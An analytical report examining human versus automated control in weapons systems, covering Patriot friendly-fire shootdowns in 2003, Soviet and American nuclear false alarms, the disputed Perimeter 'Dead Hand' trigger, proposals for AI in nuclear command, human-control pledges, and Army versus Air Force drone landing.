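The full military investigations are mostly secret. Ten months after White's death, while the Army was praising Patriot's performance, Riggs (2004) complained of that secrecy in *Blue On Blue*, a Texas television investigation. Central Command, which ran the war, later put a summary of its findings online. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) and another news report, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describe that summary. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises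 the secretary of defense, published three pages of conclusions from a classified review. These sources differ from one another and from Hawley on several points.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the crew have to decide about the Tornado? | Ministry of Defence: about one minute | Hawley: less than 10 seconds |
| Who or what fired at the Tornado? | Ministry of Defence: the crew launched the missile | Defense Science Board: Patriot's operating protocol in the war was "largely automatic" |
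| What did the operators see on 2 April? | The Washington Post: an F/A-18, which they took for an Iraqi missile | Hawley: a false track with no object behind it |
| What did the command post want? | *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*: to launch an interceptor quickly | Hawley: to get the launchers ready |
| How many friendly-fire incidents involved Patriot? | Defense Science Board: three | Hawley: two |

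The conflicting accounts of the mode may both be correct. Hawley describes the batteries of 2 April as being in automatic mode *for ballistic missiles*, which suggests that a crew could choose the mode by type of threat. If so, a battery could have fired at ballistic missiles automatically and still needed a person to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

The two times for the Tornado are harder to reconcile. They may start from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the computer finally classified it. The difference matters because a crew could ask a neighbouring unit whether any aircraft were due home in a minute, but not in ten seconds. The British figure should carry more weight, since it comes from an inquiry into that one event with access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and the witnesses' statements. Hawley gives his in passing while discussing how little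 time Patriot crews have.

Hawley's accounts of the F/A-18 incident differ. In 2007 he wrote that the system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and in 2017 that it had produced a false track and the jet was simply in the wrong place. These errors would need different remedies. Better IFF might save a misclassified aircraft, but it wouldn't help with a false track, because there is no aircraft to answer the query. According to The Washington Post, two batteries and the command centre all believed the missile was real. Their agreement was weak confirmation, however, if the same interference affected both radars or if the command centre relied on the batteries' reports.

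In the third incident, an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot had mistakenly tracked the fighter first, and that the fighter bombed a radar in response. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* also says that Patriot targeted a third aircraft. Hawley leaves the incident out because he counts only Patriot's own shots. It is still relevant to the harm a false classification can do, because a pilot who thinks a missile battery is about to fire has good reason to shoot first.

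### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board gives the number of coalition flights during the 30 days of the war as 41,000. In that time Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, eight of them certainly with success and the ninth probably. The Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to one. (Dividing 41,000 by nine gives about 4,600.)

Suppose the computer, crew and IFF together wrongly shot down one friendly flight in every 20,000. They would correctly spare 99.995 percent of friendly flights, but over 41,000 flights they would be expected to shoot down about two, which is what happened. Those two were also 18 percent of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged. Both percentages are correct, but a commander who hears only the 99.995 percent figure will trust the system far more than one who hears only that 18 percent of the targets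 engaged were friendly.

The mix of traffic explains the gap. If Iraq had fired 900 ballistic missiles and Patriot had engaged them all with the same error rate, two mistaken shots would have been about 0.2 percent of its engagements. The Board similarly described Patriot's automatic protocol as suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly matched to this war.

The 18 percent figure also combines different results for two kinds of target. When American units fired at what the computer classified as a ballistic missile, they were right nine times out of ten. They fired only once at what it classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the target was actually the Tornado.

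If Patriot wrongly shot down one friendly aircraft in every 20,000 flights, a war of this size would still have about a 13 percent chance of passing without such a shootdown. A clean record in one war, like Patriot's in 1991, is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Peacetime tests are even weaker evidence, because a test with 500 friendly flights would have only a 2.5 percent chance of producing a wrongful shootdown at that rate. Testers would need about 60,000 flights without one to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 20,000. They can learn much more by counting misclassified tracks, which are more common than shootdowns because other safeguards usually catch them. Patriot's testers did see such errors, but the Army did not act on them.

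The figure of one in 20,000 is rough because it rests on only two events, and the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. Counting flights is also an imperfect way to measure exposure, since many went nowhere near a battery while others passed several. The Board noted that about 60 Patriot units could together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Some aircraft were also in far more danger than the average suggests, such as one with a failed IFF set descending towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters.

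### The Air Force takes back the right to fire

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its controllers specifically authorised the shot. It could impose this rule because the Army's Patriot units were under its operational control, and the air operations centre, led by an Air Force general, had tactical control of all air defence in the war.

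The new rule came close to a ban on firing at ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time to ask permission. In Hawley's words, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot did not fire again in that campaign, and by luck Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for it to stop, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction could have done. It would be a mistake to conclude that it was harmless, just as it had been a mistake to conclude from 1991 that automatic mode was safe.

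The restriction only partly addressed the causes of the shootdowns, which counts against the explanation that it was imposed because of lessons learned from them. An Air Force controller might have known that a Tornado was on its way home, which the isolated battery's crew did not know. On 2 April, however, the command post believed the batteries' report of a missile, and a controller higher up with no other sensor data on the object might have believed it too. The Defense Science Board found that the links for sharing and comparing tracks between Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft were "simply not there".

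The Air Force also probably wasn't acting on an inquiry's findings, because it imposed the rule during the war. The Board began work only in August 2003, and the British published their summary in May 2004. An emergency halt was still reasonable. Patriot had shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days, the second after commanders had taken a precaution in response to the first, and nobody yet knew why. The Air Force was also responsible for everyone flying in the campaign, so it had more reason than the Army to worry about a mistaken shot. It was not simply protecting its own airmen, since the dead belonged to the Royal Air Force and the US Navy.

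This account of the restriction comes from Hawley, who worked for the service that lost the authority. The Board's public summary does not mention the restriction. Letters between the two services would show whether the Air Force was mainly concerned with safety, blame or control, just as the letters about SAGE and Missile Master show its main concern in the 1950s.

Hawley wrote in January 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over any Patriot shot. Those arrangements may not have still applied in 2025 or 2026, because a higher command can return engagement authority as quickly as it withdrew it, and can do so for a single region or type of threat.

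### The dangerous middle ground

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army's researchers how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley led the work that followed and concluded that Patriot was in what researchers call the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The computer was too unreliable to leave alone, but it did so much of the work that operators could not easily step in when it failed.

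Serious errors are so rare that it is almost impossible for operators to catch them. If the system made one serious error in every 20,000 flights, a crew that watched 100 friendly flights per shift would see one about every 200 shifts. Each uneventful shift would give the crew another reason to trust the computer, and the error would look like an ordinary track.

Giving operators more control has drawbacks, and so does giving them less. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Yet Hawley accepts that a large salvo of missiles calls for automation. The Board expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, so a crew could need automation and close operator control within a few minutes of each other. Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents. This is in tension with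 his many proposals for better training, because on that theory training could make shootdowns rarer but never rule them out.

The Army accepted that the system was not always right, added oversight to the chain of decisions before a shot, and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification of a track. It also tried a larger battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement.

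It tested this command post and new software in 2006. By Hawley's account, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit taking part had not reached the required standard in training, so no one could tell from the test whether the new arrangements were at fault. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly left out the problems with crews and training.

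The Army changed its training and careers more slowly than its equipment. The Army board that investigated the shootdowns had called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard. In 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not much longer than before, and that the Army still moved soldiers on before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued in operational tests, particularly when a test departed from its script and crews met situations they had not trained for.

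## Testimony on nuclear warning in the Soviet Union and the United States

During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers had to judge within minutes whether an alarm signaled a real nuclear attack, and a mistake could have helped start a nuclear war. The United States has since declassified many records of its own false alarms. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds almost no documents on the Soviet ones, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from memoirs and interviews. The witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever built a machine that could order a nuclear strike by itself.

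### Minutes of warning

In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine offshore could arrive sooner and destroy the radars and command posts that an American response depended on.

American satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself. Because the two kinds of sensor measure different things, a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so radar confirmation came late. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing in an interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995),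 a study for the Pentagon. Satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but radar would confirm it only about 14 minutes before. The order to launch would take 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles would take 60 seconds to get ready. If the leaders were alive, could talk to one another and took 10 minutes to decide, less than three minutes would remain.

A country facing a nuclear attack can launch on warning, before any warhead lands; launch under attack, after the first explosions but before the last; or ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. According to Podvig, a Soviet commission in the late 1960s rejected launching on warning in favour of riding out an attack. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack as well.

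The firing rule for air defence helps explain this choice. If launching at a country that has not attacked would do 100 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, leaders should launch only when they are about 99 percent sure. Strong silos and spare command posts raise that threshold further, because leaders who wait can still retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document that Podvig cites, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

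### Petrov's alarm

The Soviet warning satellites, known as Oko ("eye"), entered service in late 1982, before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). They sent data to a command centre south of Moscow, where a computer classified each signal. The system's designers were proud that a computer did this instead of a person, but operators could also view the sensors' picture.

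Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more a few minutes later. The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who spent most of his working hours refining the system's software. "I just sat there for a few seconds," he recalled, as quoted in Intel Today's *On This Day — Stanislav Petrov Saves the World from Nuclear War* (2025). His crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. But the visual picture showed no launch, and Petrov told the next command centre that the alarm was false.

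The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was about to deploy new Pershing II missiles in Europe. Petrov still thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had given false alarms before. He had good reason to doubt the machine, so this was not algorithm aversion. A commission later found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

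Petrov could assess the alarm and report on it, but he could not launch a missile or stop a launch. The system appears to have sent the alarm up the chain of command without waiting for his approval. The command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him. Only the General Staff's duty officer would have called the country's leaders. Podvig thinks that call had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

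In peacetime, the Soviet command system could not transmit a launch order. If Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, they could have sent a "preliminary command" that physically connected the system so that it could. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig therefore argues that popular accounts exaggerate the danger, and that others would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov. His account of the procedure is persuasive, but it does not establish what frightened leaders would have done. Petrov could not have known either, and his report made a mistake by his superiors less likely.

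Soviet officers had rejected false alarms from automated systems before. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 missile-force command centres an automatic order to go on alert, and officers at all but one recognised it as an error. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack to show the system to a visiting party official, without telling headquarters. The false alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact.

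### How Perimeter worked

Waiting for explosions before retaliating was risky because the first ones might kill everyone entitled to order a reply. The Soviet system meant to address this risk, Perimeter, combined a protected command post with rockets that could broadcast launch orders after an attack had destroyed normal communications. Americans usually call it the "Dead Hand", although some witnesses use that name only for a fully automatic version.

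The leadership had to activate the system first, probably with the preliminary command. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In his account, the General Staff sent part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station near Moscow, which could then act without further orders.

Sensors then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure. Other equipment checked whether the command post could still reach the General Staff. The system required both signs of an explosion and a loss of contact. This protected against a single fault, but an earthquake could shake the ground and cut the cables at the same time. When Hines asked Korobushin about earthquakes, the general replied that "the system is not on" and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis.

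In the versions that included people, a small duty crew acted next, and then the command rockets took off. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, the rockets would broadcast the launch order and codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their own crews.

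The Soviet Union tested this last part on 13 November 1984. A rocket launched from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, sent an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, but at first saw nothing unusual in them. The test is good evidence that the command rockets worked, but it does not settle whether a person or a sensor would have launched them in a war.

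### The disputed trigger

General Korobushin told Hines in Moscow in December 1992 that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Nine months later, Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But Surikov said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and according to Hines's notes it "was never realized".

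*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) compares these statements with others in the same study.

| Witness | Position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Responsible for the missile forces' control systems | In place by 1992, switched off until a crisis |
| Vitalii Katayev | Adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | Deployed, for use only in a crisis |
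| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of a leading missile research institute | Designed by his team, rejected by Akhromeyev |
| Andrian Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | Explored, then abandoned as too dangerous and unreliable |
| Blair's interviewees | Unnamed designers and operators | A small crew carries out mechanical steps and machines do the rest |

Each witness had some reason to know. Korobushin's post was closest to the system's daily operation. Surikov, however, was admitting that his superiors had rejected his design, and people seldom invent that kind of admission. Danilevich advised the office that would have made the decision. Akhromeyev could have settled the matter, but he died in 1991.

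Some of the conflict between these accounts may come from imprecise language. Korobushin may have been describing the whole of Perimeter, which did exist, and leaving out a human step he thought trivial. He may also have wanted a recent enemy to believe that an attack on Moscow would be useless. If another institute later built a trigger, Surikov may not have known about it. His account is consistent with the 1984 test, because the Soviet Union could have tested the rockets without adopting his sensors.

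Documents are more reliable here than any of the witnesses. Podvig reports that Soviet papers from the 1980s discuss an automatic mode that leaders could switch on in a "threatening period" after warning the enemy. They also show that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the system never operated in that mode. David Hoffman, a journalist who interviewed several of the people involved for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes a semi-automatic system with a few duty officers in a deep bunker. The Soviet Union most probably designed an automatic trigger but kept people in the launch process. Podvig cautions that outsiders do not know how much freedom the reserve command post had.

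Those people would probably have had little control. The officers in the bunker would have lost contact with Moscow while their instruments reported nuclear explosions. They could have refused or delayed, but they would have had almost no way to check the readings. Blair's description of their work as "mechanical procedures" suggests that the designers did not expect much judgment from them. In this report's terms, they were in the loop, with formal authority and little information.

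### What an interview can establish

Many of the interviewees were uneasy. Hines and colleagues write that some refused to be taped, so several of the published records, including Korobushin's, are based on notes or were written from memory afterwards; Korobushin's comes from notes. The researchers tried to interview people alone so that witnesses would not adjust their stories to suit one another, but Korobushin spoke in Katayev's office, and Katayev took part.

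Translation is a further difficulty. Korobushin called the Soviet plan an *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, a "retaliatory-meeting strike", and described a force that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. Gennady Khromov, who had worked for the Soviet military-industrial commission, insisted that the term meant launching after the first warheads had exploded. Podvig's edited book presented launch on warning as a main Soviet option, but he now thinks the Soviet leaders did not plan to rely on it.

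People can also misremember the date of a real event. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, recounted how a military assistant, William Odom, woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when Odom rang again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) dates the call to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to 3 June 1980. Odom's notes from the time, later declassified, raise doubts about whether the call happened at all.

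Leaders can also exaggerate their own part. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and the next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase" to confer with his commanders. Podvig finds no disinterested source who confirms this, and cites some evidence that aides merely demonstrated the suitcase to him the day after the launch.

Interviews are much better at recording what people feared and how they reasoned. Archives rarely state why someone made a decision, as Hines and colleagues argued in defence of using interviews. A witness who misremembers a date by seven months may still remember accurately that he expected an American attack. But interviews alone are weak evidence that a secret machine existed in a particular form, especially when the witness never had to show it to anyone.

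### Why Soviet leaders wanted it and why they held back

The interviewees agree most on the fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can respond. Nearly all told Hines and colleagues they had believed the United States was preparing to strike first. Katayev said the Pershing II missiles could not reach most Soviet missiles, so their only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow. His department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty at night. Danilevich, though, denied that the General Staff had ever feared an immediate attack.

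A second motive was to avoid launching on a false warning. Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, who both worked on Perimeter, said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes Zheleznyakov as saying it was there "to cool down all these hotheads". If leaders knew that retaliation was certain even after their deaths, they could wait to see whether an alarm was real. Secrecy fits this explanation better than it fits deterrence, since a system can reassure the leaders who control it even if the enemy doesn't know it exists. The restraint works only if the automatic part is more reliable than those leaders. This explanation also flatters the system's designers.

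Soviet leaders were also reluctant to trust their subordinates or one another. The designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision. The General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The early-warning system also served as a check on the supreme commander. According to the 2001 chapter, the launch order could not go out until the system had registered an attack, unless the defence minister joined the supreme commander in ordering staff to enter the signal by hand. Perimeter's rockets could bypass local crews who might be dead or hesitate.

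The United States relied more on officers. Blair reports that from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions. Perimeter's conditions were much the same. The two countries had the same fear but divided the work differently between people and equipment, which suggests that speed and vulnerability do not determine how far a state will automate.

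Finally, some Soviet leaders did not want a machine to begin a nuclear war. According to the 2001 chapter, planners worried that the automatic sequence might be impossible to stop once it had started. Personal dread also mattered. A general recalled that during a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when asked to push a button and asked his defence minister, "this is definitely an exercise?" He seems unlikely to have approved a system that would push the button for him, although a man so frightened might equally have been glad to be spared the decision.

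### The American false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian headquarters that assessed warnings, showed a large Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack had passed from a test into the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. NORAD's officers later said they had thought almost from the beginning that the alarm was false. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Washington of a "tremendous danger", and the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy thought the American reply was "gratuitously snotty".

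A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip sometimes replaced a zero with a 2.

At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles from submarines, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. Its staff called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The duty officer still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, because his instructions required it after any indication of attack. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified papers to reconstruct what happened next. NORAD judged the information false by 2:40, but at 2:49 officers in the Pentagon called a more senior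 conference. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The alert ended at 2:58, after 33 minutes, and missiles from Soviet territory would have landed by then.

Staff had made sensible checks within minutes. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers on the screens changed in ways that no real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by restoring the same equipment settings. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again, even though everyone knew by then that the system could produce false warnings.

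NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer looked like an attack, and added software to check that outgoing messages matched the input. It also gave its staff a screen showing what they were sending to others, which they had not been able to see before. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, in most circumstances, he should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own before alerting the bombers, which gave him back a decision that a checklist had effectively taken away. NORAD also got a separate computer for testing, which it had requested before the 1979 alarm but been refused for lack of money.

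Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, since people had corrected the machine's mistake. Time reported that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Podvig, however, concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". Officers who could see that the sensors showed no attack still gave great weight to random numbers on a screen, and the procedure kept moving them to higher levels of alert.

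Both readings are fair. The staff never came near a launch, and no one convened the final type of conference, which would have included the president. But their rejection of false alarms is only weak evidence that they could have recognised a real attack. In the 18 months to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, or about 98 a year. If the yearly chance of a Soviet attack was one in 1,000, the average detection had roughly one chance in 100,000 of being real, so a crew that dismissed every detection would almost always have been right. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with a few missiles could also have missed a real attack, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. Hart and Goldwater worried about a related case, in which stray data came just before a genuine attack.

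*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, blamed the problem on poor management and unsuitable computers. In 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring despite the repairs.

### The case for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued on the website War on the Rocks that the United States needed its own Dead Hand. They wrote that stealthy cruise missiles and fast, manoeuvrable hypersonic weapons were shortening the time between detection and impact. A president might soon have too little time to understand a warning, choose a response and send the order. They proposed that the United States consider an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces according to responses the president had chosen in advance.

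A serious argument for the proposal is that a response fixed in advance strengthens deterrence, because an enemy could no longer hope to prevent retaliation by killing the president before any order goes out. The proposal would also leave the choice of response with an elected leader, whereas pre-delegation gives it to a general.

Critics replied that such a system would have to rely on the same kind of warning data that had failed in 1979 and 1980. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's centre for AI and strongly favoured military uses of it, said that nuclear command was the one area where he would pause. Software would also have very few real nuclear attacks to learn from, and an enemy could try to fool it. Perimeter's designers avoided part of this problem by requiring the system to detect nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact. A system built to respond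 within a shrinking warning time would probably have to act before any explosion, which would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

The stronger reply is that a state can reduce its need for speed. Missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack on land, and airborne command posts exist to give them orders if the president dies. These arrangements could fail, and Lowther and McGiffin were right that communications are an attractive target. But protecting communications makes it less risky to wait, which automating the launch does not do because it only speeds up the response.

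### Promises of human control

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Peru, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first such joint statement by American and Chinese leaders, but it has no legal force and no means of verification.

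A month later Congress used its annual defence act to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred spending on any system that launched nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress. Because the 2024 policy is in a statute, a later Congress could repeal it, but the rewriting of Directive 3000.09 that the president ordered in June 2026 could not.

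The American review's promise covers actions that inform a decision as well as those that carry it out. The statement with China mentions only the decision to use the weapons, so it would allow a machine to write the warning a president relied on. The difference matters because in June 1980 people made every decision, and the trouble came from faulty data.

The promises also leave open when a human must make the decision. Perimeter with a duty crew would appear to satisfy them. A government could even defend a fully automatic version by arguing that its leaders made the decision when they switched it on. Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, was more explicit, saying that AI "should not be in the loop" on how and when a nuclear weapon is used, but he said this at a press conference.

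Russia joined neither the Western commitments of 2022 nor the statement of 2024. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president and does not rule out using automation to carry out that decision. The commander of its missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. The 2020 version of the doctrine allowed nuclear use after reliable data showed ballistic missiles on their way to Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig reads this as allowing a launch on warning, but thinks its purpose may be to keep enemies uncertain and that the older preference for waiting probably remains.

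Russia would have practical reasons to wait. According to headlines in *Early warning*, the archive of a website on Russian nuclear forces, Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites in March 2025, and its satellites were "not in good shape" that December. With so few satellites, a leader would have less evidence for judging whether an alarm was real.

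## Comparisons between services and between weapons

An accident inquiry can show why one crew fired, but not whether another service with the same machine would have fired too. If two services use nearly the same machine differently, something besides the technology must have affected how much authority each gave it. One such pair is enough to establish this, but finding out why the services differ takes many more, because two organizations that train their crews differently usually also have different missions, enemies and budgets.

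### Patriot and Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compared the automatic functions of the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis one by one. In both systems, a person can identify each track by hand or let the machine do it from the track's speed, position, IFF replies and electronic emissions. Either system can propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person stops it.

The Army and the Navy governed their automated air defenses differently. Army guidance from 2002 told Patriot crews that automatic engagement was the default mode. Critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help to identify a track, and they can still do so manually when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned crews that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might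 well be malfunctioning.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that these choices biased the Army towards trusting the machine and the Navy towards trusting human judgment, and that each bias led to a different kind of accident. Patriot crews in 2003 believed incorrect computer output, while the crew of *Vincennes* in 1988 overlooked accurate altitude data.

The documents support the first half of this argument well. The second half rests on three mistaken shots, two by Patriot and one by *Vincennes*. Even if every error were equally likely to come from too much trust or too little, whatever the service, there would be a one-in-four chance that both Patriot errors were of one kind and the *Vincennes* error was of the other.

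The weapons themselves also differ. An Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the removal of false tracks, whereas Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. A Navy crew can therefore delegate one part of the job and keep the rest, so some of what looks like naval culture may come from the software. The missions differed too. In 2003 Patriot batteries were deployed to stop ballistic missiles, which leave crews very little time to decide, and they stood beneath the routes of thousands of friendly flights.

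The 1991 manual also shows that a service can distrust its machines without being slow to fire. It instructs the crew that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

In November 2024, Kahn and colleagues described relying too much on equipment as the Army's characteristic error. The following month, the Navy's Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet after its crew wrongly believed that their IFF and data link were working. Aegis crews have now made that error as well as the one the paper associated with the Navy.

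The frigate *Sides* is a closer match to *Vincennes*, since it belonged to the same navy and was in the same waters that morning. It had no Aegis, but a data link gave it the same radar information. According to Bode and Watts, the captain of *Sides* did not fire because the airliner had not behaved like a combat aircraft, and the ship's specialists recognised the civilian code at almost the moment *Vincennes* launched. The comparison shows that the radar data did not compel anyone to shoot, but Aegis may not explain why the ships acted differently, because *Vincennes* was also fighting gunboats and the aircraft was heading towards it.

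### Landing a drone by hand

The US Army and Air Force both flew drones from the Predator family, but for years they landed them differently. The Army used enlisted operators, and an Army official in Defense One's *Should drone training be a joint operation?* (2016) called its drones "completely automated", with automatic take-off and landing and point-and-click control in between. The Air Force used officers, many of them trained on crewed aircraft, who landed the Predator themselves.

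Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) describes how the Army lands drones automatically. A small radar near the runway tracks a transponder on the drone. Software compares the drone's position with a safe descent path and sends it corrections to speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushes the drone too far off the path, the system makes it climb away and try again. Air Force crews had to land the drone themselves, using a keyboard and a narrow camera view that one general compared to looking through a soda straw. A Predator returning from a long mission was also very light, and he thought it handled almost like a paper plane in a strong crosswind.

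In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, blamed the Air Force for not paying for automatic landing even though it had lost a third of its Predators. Malenic's *Air Force Defends Against Criticism On Drone Losses* reports that Young had told the service to retrofit the whole fleet, and that it replied that its large drones would eventually get the feature.

Young's own figures suggest that automatic landing would have prevented only a modest share of the Air Force's Predator losses. Since 1994 the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. If 15 percent of those accidents happened during landing, a perfect automatic system would have saved about ten aircraft in 15 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Young expected automatic landing and better ground stations together to reduce losses by 25 percent. A spokesman said the Pentagon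 had no data for comparing the Air Force's losses with the Army's. The Register (2009) found that news outlets had reported Young's numbers differently and that his staff had issued corrections.

Later accident figures allow a rough comparison. C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018) gives figures for the Army's Gray Eagle and the smaller Shadow. Air Force Times' *Number of Air Force drone-related mishaps has remained steady since 2011* (2018) covers the Air Force's Reaper, the Predator's larger successor.

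| Drone | How it landed | Accidents in 2017 | Hours flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Reaper | By hand | 4 serious | 292,000 |
| Army Gray Eagle | Automatically | 12 of all kinds | 77,389 |
| Army Shadow | Automatically | 29 of all kinds | 77,015 |

The Reaper had about 1.4 serious accidents per 100,000 hours. From 2011 to 2017, 35 of the Gray Eagle's 54 accidents were serious. If the same share applied in 2017, the Gray Eagle had about 10 serious accidents per 100,000 hours that year, roughly seven times the Reaper's rate. On these numbers, the Reapers, which people landed by hand, were safer.

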